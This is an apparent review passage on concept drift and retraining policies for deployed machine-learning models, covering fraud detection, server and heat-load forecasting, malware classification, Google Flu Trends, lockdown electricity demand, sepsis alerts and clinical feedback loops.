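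Without retraining, the forest did not decline steadily. Its MCC was 0.5595 on the first 20,000 test transactions, peaked at 0.6099 nearly two years later, and ended at 0.5443. An operator who judged it by its first few months would have underestimated its performance for much of the period.

Simonetto and colleagues compared a fixed retraining schedule with 15 drift detectors, each at many settings. They looked for settings that no other setting beat on both score and number of retrains. With the bank's delays, the schedule was best for up to seven retrains. Above 22 retrains, detectors that monitor the model's errors matched the schedule's score with fewer retrains. The best of these detectors, HDDM-W, gives recent errors more weight. It scored 0.5871 with 32 retrains, which was higher than the best schedule's score with 136.

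HDDM-W's 32 retrains were close to the maximum of about 34 possible for an error-based detector in this backtest. After an alarm, such a detector could not raise another until the new model entered service 38 days, or about 20,000 transactions, later, and the test period contained roughly 690,000 transactions. HDDM-W raised an alarm soon after almost every release, so it behaved much like a schedule that starts a new retrain whenever the last one finishes. Its success is therefore weak evidence that it recognised particular changes.

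The detectors also had more chances to score well by luck. Simonetto and colleagues tuned every method on the initial training data, then compared the remaining settings on the complete dataset to find the best trade-offs. That comparison included at least 108 detector settings but only seven schedules.

### What the 39.86% figure measures

According to the study's abstract, ignoring delays overstates the detectors' ability to counter the drift by up to 39.86% on the bank's data. The best MCC fell by only 0.6%, from 0.5909 when the test ignored delays to 0.5871 when it included them, so the 39.86% is not a difference in accuracy.

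The 40% figure fits a comparison of the gains over never retraining. If the frozen forest scores about 0.5776, retraining gains 0.0133 in a test without delays and 0.0095 in a test with them, and 0.0133 is 40% more than 0.0095. The delays therefore remove about 29% of the gain measured without them. On this dataset, 0.01 of MCC corresponds to about 3,000 transactions, so the real gain is about 2,900 transactions, compared with about 4,000 in the test without delays.

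Delays also changed which detectors looked best. Page-Hinkley had the highest score in the test without delays, but only one of its settings remained among the best trade-offs when the researchers included delays. HDDM-W went from two settings among the best trade-offs to 17. DDM and EDDM had none in either test.

Simonetto and colleagues then halved and doubled the release delay without retuning the detectors. Shorter delays improved the results and longer ones worsened them, but the ranking changed again. Of HDDM-W's 17 settings, 16 remained among the best trade-offs when the delay was doubled, but only one did when it was halved. An operator who speeds up the release process should therefore also retune the detector.

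### Tuning and window length

In a test without delays, tuning the forest's settings once at the start raised its score more than four times as much as retraining it 20 times as often. When the researchers retrained it every 20,000 transactions, the forest scored 0.5678 with the bank's original settings and 0.5887 after tuning. The tuned forest scored 0.5842 when they retrained it only every 400,000 transactions. Repeating the tuning at every retrain gave no further benefit on the bank's data.

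Simonetto and colleagues also varied how much recent data they used for each retrain. The table shows the average MCC over seven schedules, with delays. The second dataset contains 1.1 million Lending Club loan requests from five years, and the researchers applied the bank's delays to it.

| Training window, cases | Bank transactions | Loan requests |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.5723 | 0.2721 |
| 100,000 | 0.5804 | 0.2729 |
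| 200,000 | 0.5849 | 0.2732 |
| 400,000 | 0.5857 | 0.2726 |
| All past data | 0.5841 | 0.2730 |

On the bank's data, a window of 400,000 transactions, or about two years, did better than using everything, but only by 0.0016. A window that was too short did worse by up to 0.0134. The researchers had tuned the forest on 400,000 transactions, which may have favoured a window of the same length. Window length hardly mattered for the loans. These results suggest that an operator with a slowly drifting relation loses more by discarding too much data than by keeping too much, and they do not support a strong preference for recent data.

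### Per-case updates with late labels

Waiting for a full batch of labels leaves recent evidence unused. A fraud team, for example, often learns about a fraudulent payment within days, but can confirm that a payment is genuine only after a long period without complaints. An incremental learner could use the early fraud reports as they arrive.

Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning*, tested this idea on data from Groupe BPCE, a French banking group. Customers add the account numbers of people they want to pay, and the model predicts whether a newly added account will receive a fraudulent transfer within 30 days. The data contain about 6.5 million account numbers added between September 2021 and August 2022, and at most about 0.1% of them were fraudulent. The bank identified most fraudulent accounts within days, and labelled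 accounts genuine if they had not been identified as fraudulent after 30 days.

The researchers used the first three months of data to tune and train the initial models, and tested on data from January to August 2022. They retrained the batch models once a month on complete labels. Labels for September, for example, are complete at the end of October, so a model deployed in early November is trained on data up to September, which is one to two months old while the model is in use. The incremental learners updated as soon as each label arrived.

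The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model ranks most fraudulent accounts above the genuine ones. A random ranking scores about 0.1%. XGBoost, the main batch method, builds a series of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

| Model | Average, January to August | March | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, never updated | 19.9% | 33.8% | 22.6% |
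| XGBoost, retrained on the latest month | 19.2% | 25.0% | 18.6% |
| XGBoost, last three monthly models combined | 20.7% | 24.5% | 23.8% |
| XGBoost, retrained on the latest three months | 23.4% | 32.0% | 28.9% |
| Adaptive random forest, per-case updates | 14.2% | 22.7% | 19.9% |
| Hoeffding tree, per-case updates | 8.8% | 15.3% | 16.6% |
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree, per-case updates | 2.0% | 1.8% | 6.0% |

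XGBoost trained on three months of data beat the best incremental learner, the adaptive random forest, in all eight months. Even an XGBoost model that the researchers never updated beat the adaptive random forest by almost six points on average. The comparison therefore reflects how strong the two kinds of model are as well as how they update, and it does not show how much the early fraud labels helped.

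Comparing versions of the same model is more informative about updating. XGBoost did slightly worse on average when it was retrained every month on only the latest month than when it was never retrained. A month contains only about 540 fraudulent accounts, while the frozen model had learned from three months of data. Using three months for each retrain raised the average by 4.3 points, or 22%. In March, though, the frozen model beat every retrained one, which led Amekoe and colleagues to suggest that some kinds of fraud return.

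The researchers saw a similar pattern with TabSRA, a neural model for tables. It scored 14.8% when frozen and 15.7% when they retrained it from scratch on the latest month. Continuing to train the existing weights each month, with smaller and smaller steps, gave 18.3%, and retraining from scratch on three months gave 18.9%. Old data helped here both when the model kept its earlier weights and when the training set included earlier months.

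The Hoeffding Adaptive Tree, which adds a drift detector to the incremental Hoeffding tree, scored less than a quarter as high as the plain version. Amekoe and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of fraud. Most of the recorded errors are on genuine accounts, so the detector may discard branches that had learned to recognise a type of fraud.

Late labels are probably not the main reason the batch models did better. On artificial streams with immediate labels, XGBoost retrained from scratch also matched or beat the incremental learners on average, and it did the same at average label delays of up to 70,000 cases. Incremental trees that the researchers had tuned on the earlier regime adapted poorly after a change and recovered when that regime returned. The forest also took more than twice as long to run as XGBoost.

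Dasari's finding in favour of per-case updates came from a linear classifier with immediate labels. These results limit how far it applies to an operator for whom fraud is rare, labels arrive late and a stronger batch model is available.

Manufacturers also face the question of how to keep old knowledge. The Munich Center for Machine Learning lists a 2026 conference paper on ReCL, a framework that reduces forgetting by using the neural network itself to store past data. The researchers tested it on standard image collections and on recordings from a high-volume precision-machining process at Bosch, and they report large gains throughout. ReCL keeps no separate set of old cases, which is useful where storage is limited. Because it preserves old answers, it suits changes in which those answers are still right.

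### Fewer retrains for a similar error

Data scientists at the Dutch bank ING forecast how much processor time and memory servers will need over the next two weeks. Each series of measurements has its own model, which the bank retrains monthly. This is manageable for a trial with 16 series, but the bank runs thousands of machines. In *Prepared for the Unknown*, Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues (2025) tested whether retraining only after a drift alarm would be enough.

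The researchers used hourly data from eight machines, recorded between February and November 2023. They trained each model on the first eight weeks and tuned it on the next two. The bank's rules on extracting model outputs prevented them from using detectors that monitor forecast errors, so they chose FEDD, which uses only the measurements. FEDD summarises an eight-week reference window and the latest two weeks by features such as their variance and how strongly each value depends on the previous one. It raises an alarm when the two summaries differ by an unusual amount. If FEDD had raised an alarm by the end of a week, the researchers retrained the model on all the data so far.

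This policy retrained 50% to 67% less often than the monthly schedule, or roughly two or three times instead of six or seven over this period. The researchers measured forecast error relative to a naive forecast that repeats the previous value. Compared with monthly retraining, the error fell for seven series, stayed the same for one and rose for eight. On average it rose by about 0.8%, but excluding one series, it fell by about 0.4%.

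The exception was the memory use of Machine 3, where the error rose by 19.2%. The next largest loss was in the same machine's processor forecasts, which were 5.7% worse. This machine had short, sudden changes. After an alarm, FEDD stops checking until it has collected enough data for a new reference window, and on this machine further changes occurred during the pause. The model retrained after the first alarm also had too little data from the new pattern to learn it. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues suggest keeping the monthly schedule for series like this and using alarms for the rest.

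Alarms could avoid so many retrains because the frozen models' error fluctuated without a clear upward trend in most series. For Machine 3's processor use, the error rose sharply in the early weeks, then fell without any retraining because the old pattern returned. Memory forecasts gradually got worse for five of the eight machines. However, nine months is a short period, and sixteen series from eight machines are too few to estimate how common machines like Machine 3 would be among thousands.

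The recorded data had missing measurements, a problem seldom found in datasets with planted drift. FEDD needs a continuous series, so the researchers joined the measurements on either side of each gap. They warn that many gaps could distort a series enough to set off a false alarm.

Retraining brought larger gains in a backtest on Munich's district heating network, which pipes hot water to buildings. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026) tested eight forecasting models over the years 2021 to 2024, both without retraining and with retraining after each KSWIN alarm. Retraining lowered the average error by 4.4% in 2021 and by a larger percentage each year after that.

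The average hides large differences between models. Over the four years, retraining cut the error of one XGBoost forecaster from 30.0% to 19.3% of the average heat load, and that of a similar tree-based model from 26.2% to 18.8%. Retraining made two others, a linear model and a simple neural network, less accurate. The drift and the alarms were the same for all eight models, so whether retraining helps depends on the model as well as on the data.

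Neither the size of the shift in the data nor the number of alarms consistently predicted how much retraining would help in a given year. This agrees with the evidence that input drift alone is a poor guide. Two large pretrained forecasters, which the researchers did not retrain, had a lower error than the eight models, whether or not those eight were retrained. The forecasters adapt through the recent measurements they receive as input, like the frozen tabular networks in the stream experiments. Refitting all eight models took three minutes on average, so computing time gave little reason to retrain less often. In an organisation that checks every new model by hand, the checks would take far longer.

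### Malware and its authors

Malware changes faster than most things a classifier has to recognise. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared three policies on 23,190 malicious Android programs dated from 2005 to 2020. The programs belong to five families, including adware that displays unwanted advertisements and a Trojan that secretly sends expensive text messages.

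The classifiers had to distinguish one malware family from another. For each of the 20 ordered pairs of families, the researchers sorted the programs of one family by date and divided them into batches of 50. In each batch, they used the first 30 programs for training and the last 20 for testing. The second class was a fixed set of 50 programs from the other family, also split into 30 for training and 20 for testing.

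They trained a frozen model on the first batch only. Periodic retraining fitted a new model to every batch. Alarm-based retraining fitted one only after a detector had judged that the inputs had changed, because labels are scarce in this field. The researchers tried three such detectors:

- a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around typical programs and raises an alarm when the proportion of programs outside it changes
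- a clustering method, which raises an alarm when the programs begin to form clearer or less clear groups
- maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution

The table shows the results for a small neural network, averaged over the 20 pairs, with middling settings for the detectors.

| Policy | Accuracy | Retrains saved, compared with every batch |
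|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 82.5% | all |
| Alarm from clustering | 94.8% | 58% |
| Alarm from one-class support vector machine | 94.9% | 65% |
| Alarm from maximum mean discrepancy | 93.8% | 69% |
| Retrained on every batch | 96.7% | none |

Alarm-based retraining gave most of the benefit with less than half the retrains. The design makes the benefit of retraining look larger than it would be in use. Every model trained on just 60 programs, so the frozen one had learned very little about its families. Labels were also available at once, so a new model could be used on the programs that came directly after its training data.

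The researchers also tuned each model on the same 40 programs they used to test it, trying up to 100 settings. They describe the results as an upper bound on performance and argue that the tuning affects all policies alike, but it probably favours retraining. With 40 test programs, an accuracy near 95% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the best of many settings will often look good by luck. A policy that fits a new model to every batch benefits from this luck each time, while the frozen model benefits only in the first batch because its settings then stay fixed. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the 14-point gap between the two, but the true gap is probably smaller.

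The dates are also imprecise. Nobody records when an attacker writes a program, so the dataset uses the date the program was last modified, and the researchers discarded dates that were obviously wrong. Errors in the remaining dates mix old and new programs within a batch and can blur a real change.

Berruz Chungata and colleagues note that attackers modify malware both to add functions and to evade detectors, so part of the drift is a reaction to detection. The programs in the dataset evolved in response to the security software of their day, and they stay the same in the backtest whichever policy the researchers test. If a security company had used one of these classifiers and retrained it often, attackers would have had a reason to change their programs sooner, and the new model might have gone out of date faster than one would expect from the 96.7%. A backtest can't measure this effect,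 which could reverse the ranking of two policies with similar scores.

### The Electricity benchmark

On some recorded datasets, drift detectors score well for the wrong reason. Electricity, one of the most widely used datasets in drift research, contains 45,312 half-hourly records from 943 days. The task is to predict whether the price is going up or down, from inputs such as the day of the week, the current price and demand. Price movements often last for hours, so consecutive labels are often the same.

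Suppose that two labels are equally common, that each label matches the previous one 85% of the time, and that nothing else in the past helps to predict the next one. A rule that ignores the inputs and copies the last label is right 85% of the time. If a model that has learned the relation between the inputs and the price is right 75% of the time, replacing it with the copying rule would raise accuracy by ten percentage points, even though the rule does not use that relation.

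The more false alarms a drift detector raises, the closer a model's predictions can come to copying the last label. After each alarm, the operator discards the model, and the new one starts with only a few recent cases. Most of them have the same label, so the new model predicts that label. Its accuracy falls as it collects more cases. A model that predicts the majority of the last three labels is right 76% of the time, but one that uses the last 101 is right only about 54% of the time. The detector with the most false alarms may therefore rank first in accuracy.

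Correcting the score for chance doesn't remove the problem. With two equally common labels, copying at 85% accuracy has a kappa of 0.70, which looks like real skill. A better check is to compare the model with the copying rule directly:

skill = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is the model's accuracy and c is that of the copying rule. A model that is right 80% of the time has a skill of −0.33 on this stream, so an operator would do better to copy the last label.

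The false advantage also depends on receiving each label before the next prediction. Under the same assumptions, if the newest available label is k half-hours old, it matches the label being predicted with probability (1 + 0.7ᵏ)/2.

| Age of the newest label, half-hours | Accuracy of copying it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85% |
| 2 | 74.5% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 51% |

After five hours, copying is hardly better than guessing. Real prices also follow a daily cycle, so a label from exactly one day earlier may still be useful, but a freshly reset model can't use the last few labels if it hasn't received them.

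The Electricity test by Simonetto and colleagues did not have this advantage. They trained the first model on about a year of data and used retraining intervals of at least 480 records, or ten days. With the bank's delays of 10 days for labels and 28 for release, no schedule, not even retraining every ten days, and no detector beat the model that they never retrained. Each new model lacked the latest 38 days of data when it entered service, and it replaced one trained on a whole year.

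With shorter delays of one day for labels and nine days for release, detectors that monitor errors offered the best trade-offs for 12 or more retrains, but never retraining was still best for fewer. Accuracy, measured by MCC, fell by more than 5% as the release delay increased from half to double the nine days. HDDM-W had 17 settings among the best trade-offs at the bank but none on Electricity, where a related method, HDDM-A, had seven.

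## Reports from models in use

Reports from live systems cover what a backtest leaves out, such as engineers who ignore alarms and staff whose response to a prediction changes the outcome. They can show that a kind of failure happens and how people reacted to it, but not how often it happens, because few organisations publish their failures and unnoticed failures go unreported. An operator also usually runs one policy at a time, so a report rarely shows what another policy would have done.

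### Google Flu Trends

In November 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which used the volume of certain searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits due to flu-like illness. The estimates came out one to two weeks before the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The developers had picked about 40 searches from 50 million candidates, according to how closely their volume followed the CDC's figures from 2003 to 2008.

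Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of swine flu in the United States in spring 2009. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, traced much of the problem to searches about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, which made up 48% of the model's search volume. During the pandemic, people made fewer of these searches for a given level of illness. The relation between inputs and target had changed, and the estimates were on average 1.4 percentage points too low. Searches for "symptoms of flu" kept following the official figures.

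Google released a revised model on 24 September 2009, more than seven weeks after the first wave ended. It used about 160 search terms, and its training data covered the original years and the pandemic up to mid-September. The table gives the root-mean-square error in percentage points.

| Model | First wave, March to August 2009 | Second wave, August to December 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 2.3 |
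| Revised | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The revised model's result on the first wave is weak evidence because Google had trained it on those weeks. The second wave is a better test. Google had trained the model on the first six weeks of that wave, but the October peak came later, and the revised model followed it much more closely than the old one did.

Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, found that after its early success, Flu Trends overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point in the 2012–13 season, it predicted more than double the CDC's figure. Cook and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, had written that the company updated its models every year, but Lazer and colleagues reported that the 2009 version ran with no announced changes until October 2013.

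Some of the later error probably came from drift that Google caused. In June 2011 the company reported that its search engine now suggested additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it returned possible diagnoses for symptoms such as fever and cough. Both changes can increase flu-related searches without an increase in flu. Lazer and colleagues found that searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, moved closely with the model's errors. Outsiders can't test this explanation fully, because Google never published the model's list of search terms.

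Other errors came from poor modelling. The original developers compared 50 million searches with only 1,152 data points, so many searches would have matched by chance. They removed some by hand, including searches about high school basketball, which is popular in flu season. A search that follows flu only because both peak in winter would fail to track a spring outbreak even if nobody changed how they searched, so part of the 2009 miss was probably not caused by drift.

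The model also made no use of the CDC's recent figures, although figures three weeks old predicted current flu better than Flu Trends did. Lazer and colleagues measured a mean absolute error of 0.486 for Flu Trends, 0.311 for a simple projection from older CDC data and 0.232 for a combination of the two that also used Flu Trends' own recent errors. An operator can use recent errors to correct the estimates every week without knowing what caused them. For example, if the latest official figures show that the estimates have been 50% too high, the operator can divide the next one by 1.5.

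Google recalibrated its Flu Trends model again for the 2013–14 season, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. Lazer and colleagues evaluated the model's performance that season in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*.

### Electricity demand in lockdown

The COVID-19 lockdowns of 2020 were an abrupt change with a known date, followed by a partial return to earlier conditions. At EDF, the main French electricity provider, forecasts of national demand are usually off by about 1%. In the first weeks of lockdown they were off by about 5%, and experts had to correct them by hand.

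In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) then ran a backtest to find out what would have worked better. The frozen model adds up separate effects, such as those of temperature, weekday and the previous day's demand. Most of the adaptive versions keep these effects fixed but give each a multiplier, which a Kalman filter adjusts after every new observation. The filter's settings determine how fast the multipliers can change. The table shows the average error as a percentage of demand.

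| Forecaster | September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Multipliers assumed constant | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Multipliers allowed to drift | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Drift, plus a jump at the start of lockdown | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Adjusted to Italian lockdown data | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Weighted combination of 12 forecasters | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

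A filter that assumed constant multipliers barely improved on the frozen model because, as in a plain average, a few weeks of lockdown data had little weight against a long history. Letting the multipliers drift improved the forecasts without making them worse in the stable period. The best single forecaster also had to be given the date lockdown began. Governments announce lockdowns, but most drift has no known start date.

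The frozen model's error fell by about a third in the second period, probably because demand was moving back towards its old pattern. An operator who compared a retrained model with the frozen one only in April would have overestimated how much retraining still helped in June.

There is little evidence on how models trained on lockdown data performed once lockdown ended. The Italian experiment comes closest. Italy locked down a week before France, so Obst and colleagues measured how their Italian model had to change and applied the same changes, scaled for the size of the country, to the French one. On the first two days of the French lockdown, this cut the root-mean-square error from 3,005 to 1,984 megawatts. In the second period, weeks later, the adjusted model did about twice as badly as the frozen one because Italian demand was recovering faster than French demand. Further training on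 French data brought the adjusted model's error down to 1.72%.

A forecaster that treated every day as a Saturday was less accurate than the frozen model in all three periods. In the first month of lockdown, however, it underestimated demand while the other forecasters overestimated it, and adding it to the combination lowered the error from 3.01% to 2.54%. In the second period, adding it raised the error slightly, from 1.44% to 1.49%.

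### Sepsis alerts switched off

The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) explain that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of these researchers chaired the committee that decided to pause the alerts.

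Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the same model's alerts in four health systems. Between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 while the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so these counts do not prove that it had fallen. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If only patients without alerts had left, the share of patients with alerts would have risen to about 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients or from patients whose scores rose, and many of these patients may have been gravely ill. More than a quarter of patients admitted with COVID-19 in the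 first wave died or needed transfer to intensive care.

Even so, the count would have been a useful warning, because it needs no labels. The share of patients with an alert had stayed between 9% and 10% for eight weeks, then rose to 11% a week after the first case and 15% after two weeks, before the nurses' complaints led to the pause. Pausing the alerts was also a sensible response to a change that nobody yet understood. Retraining would have required reliable sepsis diagnoses for a few weeks of patients with a new disease.

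### Models that change their own training data

A model can itself cause concept drift by working well. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. When clinicians respond to an alert with fluids and a steroid and prevent the drop, the record shows a high-risk patient whose blood pressure never became dangerously low.

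In an invented example, 1,000 of a hospital's patients each year have a certain set of warning signs, and 400 of them would go into shock without extra treatment. A model trained before any alerts existed therefore estimates their risk at 40%, and it raises an alert for any risk of 20% or more. Staff treat 800 of the 1,000, and treatment prevents three quarters of the shocks. Of the 320 treated patients who would have gone into shock, 80 still do, as do 80 of the 200 untreated patients. The hospital records 160 cases, or 16%.

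| Year | Does the model raise alerts? | Shocks per 1,000 patients with warning signs | Risk a model learns from that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 160 | 16% |
| 2, after retraining | No | 400 | 40% |
| 3, after retraining | Yes | 160 | 16% |

A model retrained on the first year's data learns that the warning signs are fairly harmless, so it stops sending alerts and 240 more patients go into shock. The next retraining restores the alerts, and the cycle repeats. Training on all past data only delays the problem. After one year without alerts and six with them, the average risk in the data is 19.4%, and the alerts stop.

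A drift detector would not prevent this. It would correctly detect that the relation between warning signs and recorded outcomes has changed, with shock now following 16% of alerts instead of 40%. The retrained model would also be accurate, because 16% is the risk for patients whom staff will treat after an alert. But the decision to treat depends on the risk without treatment, which is still 40%. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* calls this "updating away useful signals".

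Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction:

risk without the model = observed risk after an alert − (model's effect on the overall outcome rate) / (share of patients with an alert)

In the example, the alerts prevent 240 shocks among 10,000 patients, so the model's effect is −0.024. A tenth of patients have an alert, and the formula gives 0.16 + 0.024/0.10 = 0.40, the original risk. A real hospital can't count prevented shocks, so it has to estimate the treatment's effect, which here is a fall in risk of 30 percentage points among the 8% of patients treated. An unrecorded difference between treated and untreated patients would bias that estimate. In simulations where the effect was well estimated, the correction recovered the model's true accuracy. The method handles only yes-or-no outcomes and a single prediction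 per patient.

The hospital could instead withhold alerts from 50 of the 1,000 patients, chosen at random. It would expect 20 shocks a year among them instead of 8, so withholding alerts would allow 12 avoidable shocks. The observed risk in this group would have a standard error of about seven points, small enough to distinguish 40% from 16%. Ansari and colleagues note that withholding alerts becomes harder to justify once they are part of standard care.

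Predictions can also cause the outcomes they predict. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance. The transplant patients go without it and die, and the retrained model puts their chance at 0%. Each prediction looks correct, so no error-based alarm goes off. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* adds that a model that gets worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients after deployment may be helping them.

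Vaid and colleagues (2023) used records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate the effects of retraining. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that a model for predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, after one retrain. A new model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% if a kidney-injury model had already been in use. When the two models ran side by side, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

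The researchers simulated the response to the predictions, so these losses depend on their assumptions and were not measured in a working hospital. The simulation supports the mechanism in the worked example and extends it to models that share patients. The kidney model prevents some deaths as well as some kidney injuries, which changes the data for every later model. Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals record which patients' care a prediction influenced. According to the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, the researchers believe the problem extends to predictive models outside medicine.

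### What engineers report

For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers about how they keep models working. Their retraining schedules ranged from hourly to every few months, and none described a scientific way of choosing a schedule. One engineer's team started a new training run whenever the last one finished, every three or four hours. Another engineer, quoted in a later version of the study (*We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, 2024), called the choice "finger to the wind". In medicine, *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* lists the threshold for retraining among the matters that still need research.

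Several engineers worried little about slow drift because they believed frequent retraining took care of it, and one could not think of a good example of slow drift at their company. This is weak evidence that retraining schedules work, because an engineer who replaces a model every day doesn't see how yesterday's model would have done. On the Electricity benchmark with long delays, no schedule beat the model that was never retrained.

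Late labels troubled the engineers more. One received feedback at least two weeks after each prediction, and sometimes none at all, and called the delay "the number one problem". Another engineer's company hired freelancers to label about 20 cases a day by hand. At that rate, even a well-tuned CUSUM would take weeks to detect a small rise in the error rate. Daily retraining can also fail when labels are missing, because the model has nothing new to learn from.

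Many teams set alerts on every input and prediction, and people silenced them because of the false alarms. One engineer estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action and admitted ignoring most of them. New staff at another company found their first turns on call so confusing that newcomers now shadow a colleague until they recognise the patterns. That company was building a model to predict which alerts engineers would act on. Because the model would learn from engineers' past responses, it could also learn to hide a kind of alert they had wrongly ignored.

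When a model fails, engineers often restore service before they look for the cause. Several keep an older or simpler model ready so they can roll back to it, an approach that Sadeghian and colleagues tested with planted drift. One team switches automatically to the simpler model if the main model's performance drops while the simpler one's stays within a set range. Most of the organisations also release new models in stages, which can take several months at one company, compared with 28 days at the Luxembourg bank. Some run the new model in "shadow mode", where it makes predictions that users never see. This doesn't work for a recommender system, because users can't react to recommendations they haven't seen.

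Others patch the output instead of retraining. One engineer's model kept failing to recognise the name of Egypt's president, which has many spellings. Retraining would have meant relabelling all the training data, so the engineer added a rule that matched similar spellings. Such rules accumulate, and another engineer thought removing them was too risky even after the model had improved, because other parts of the system might depend on them. A rule can therefore stay in force long after the conditions it was written for have changed, even if the model is retrained.
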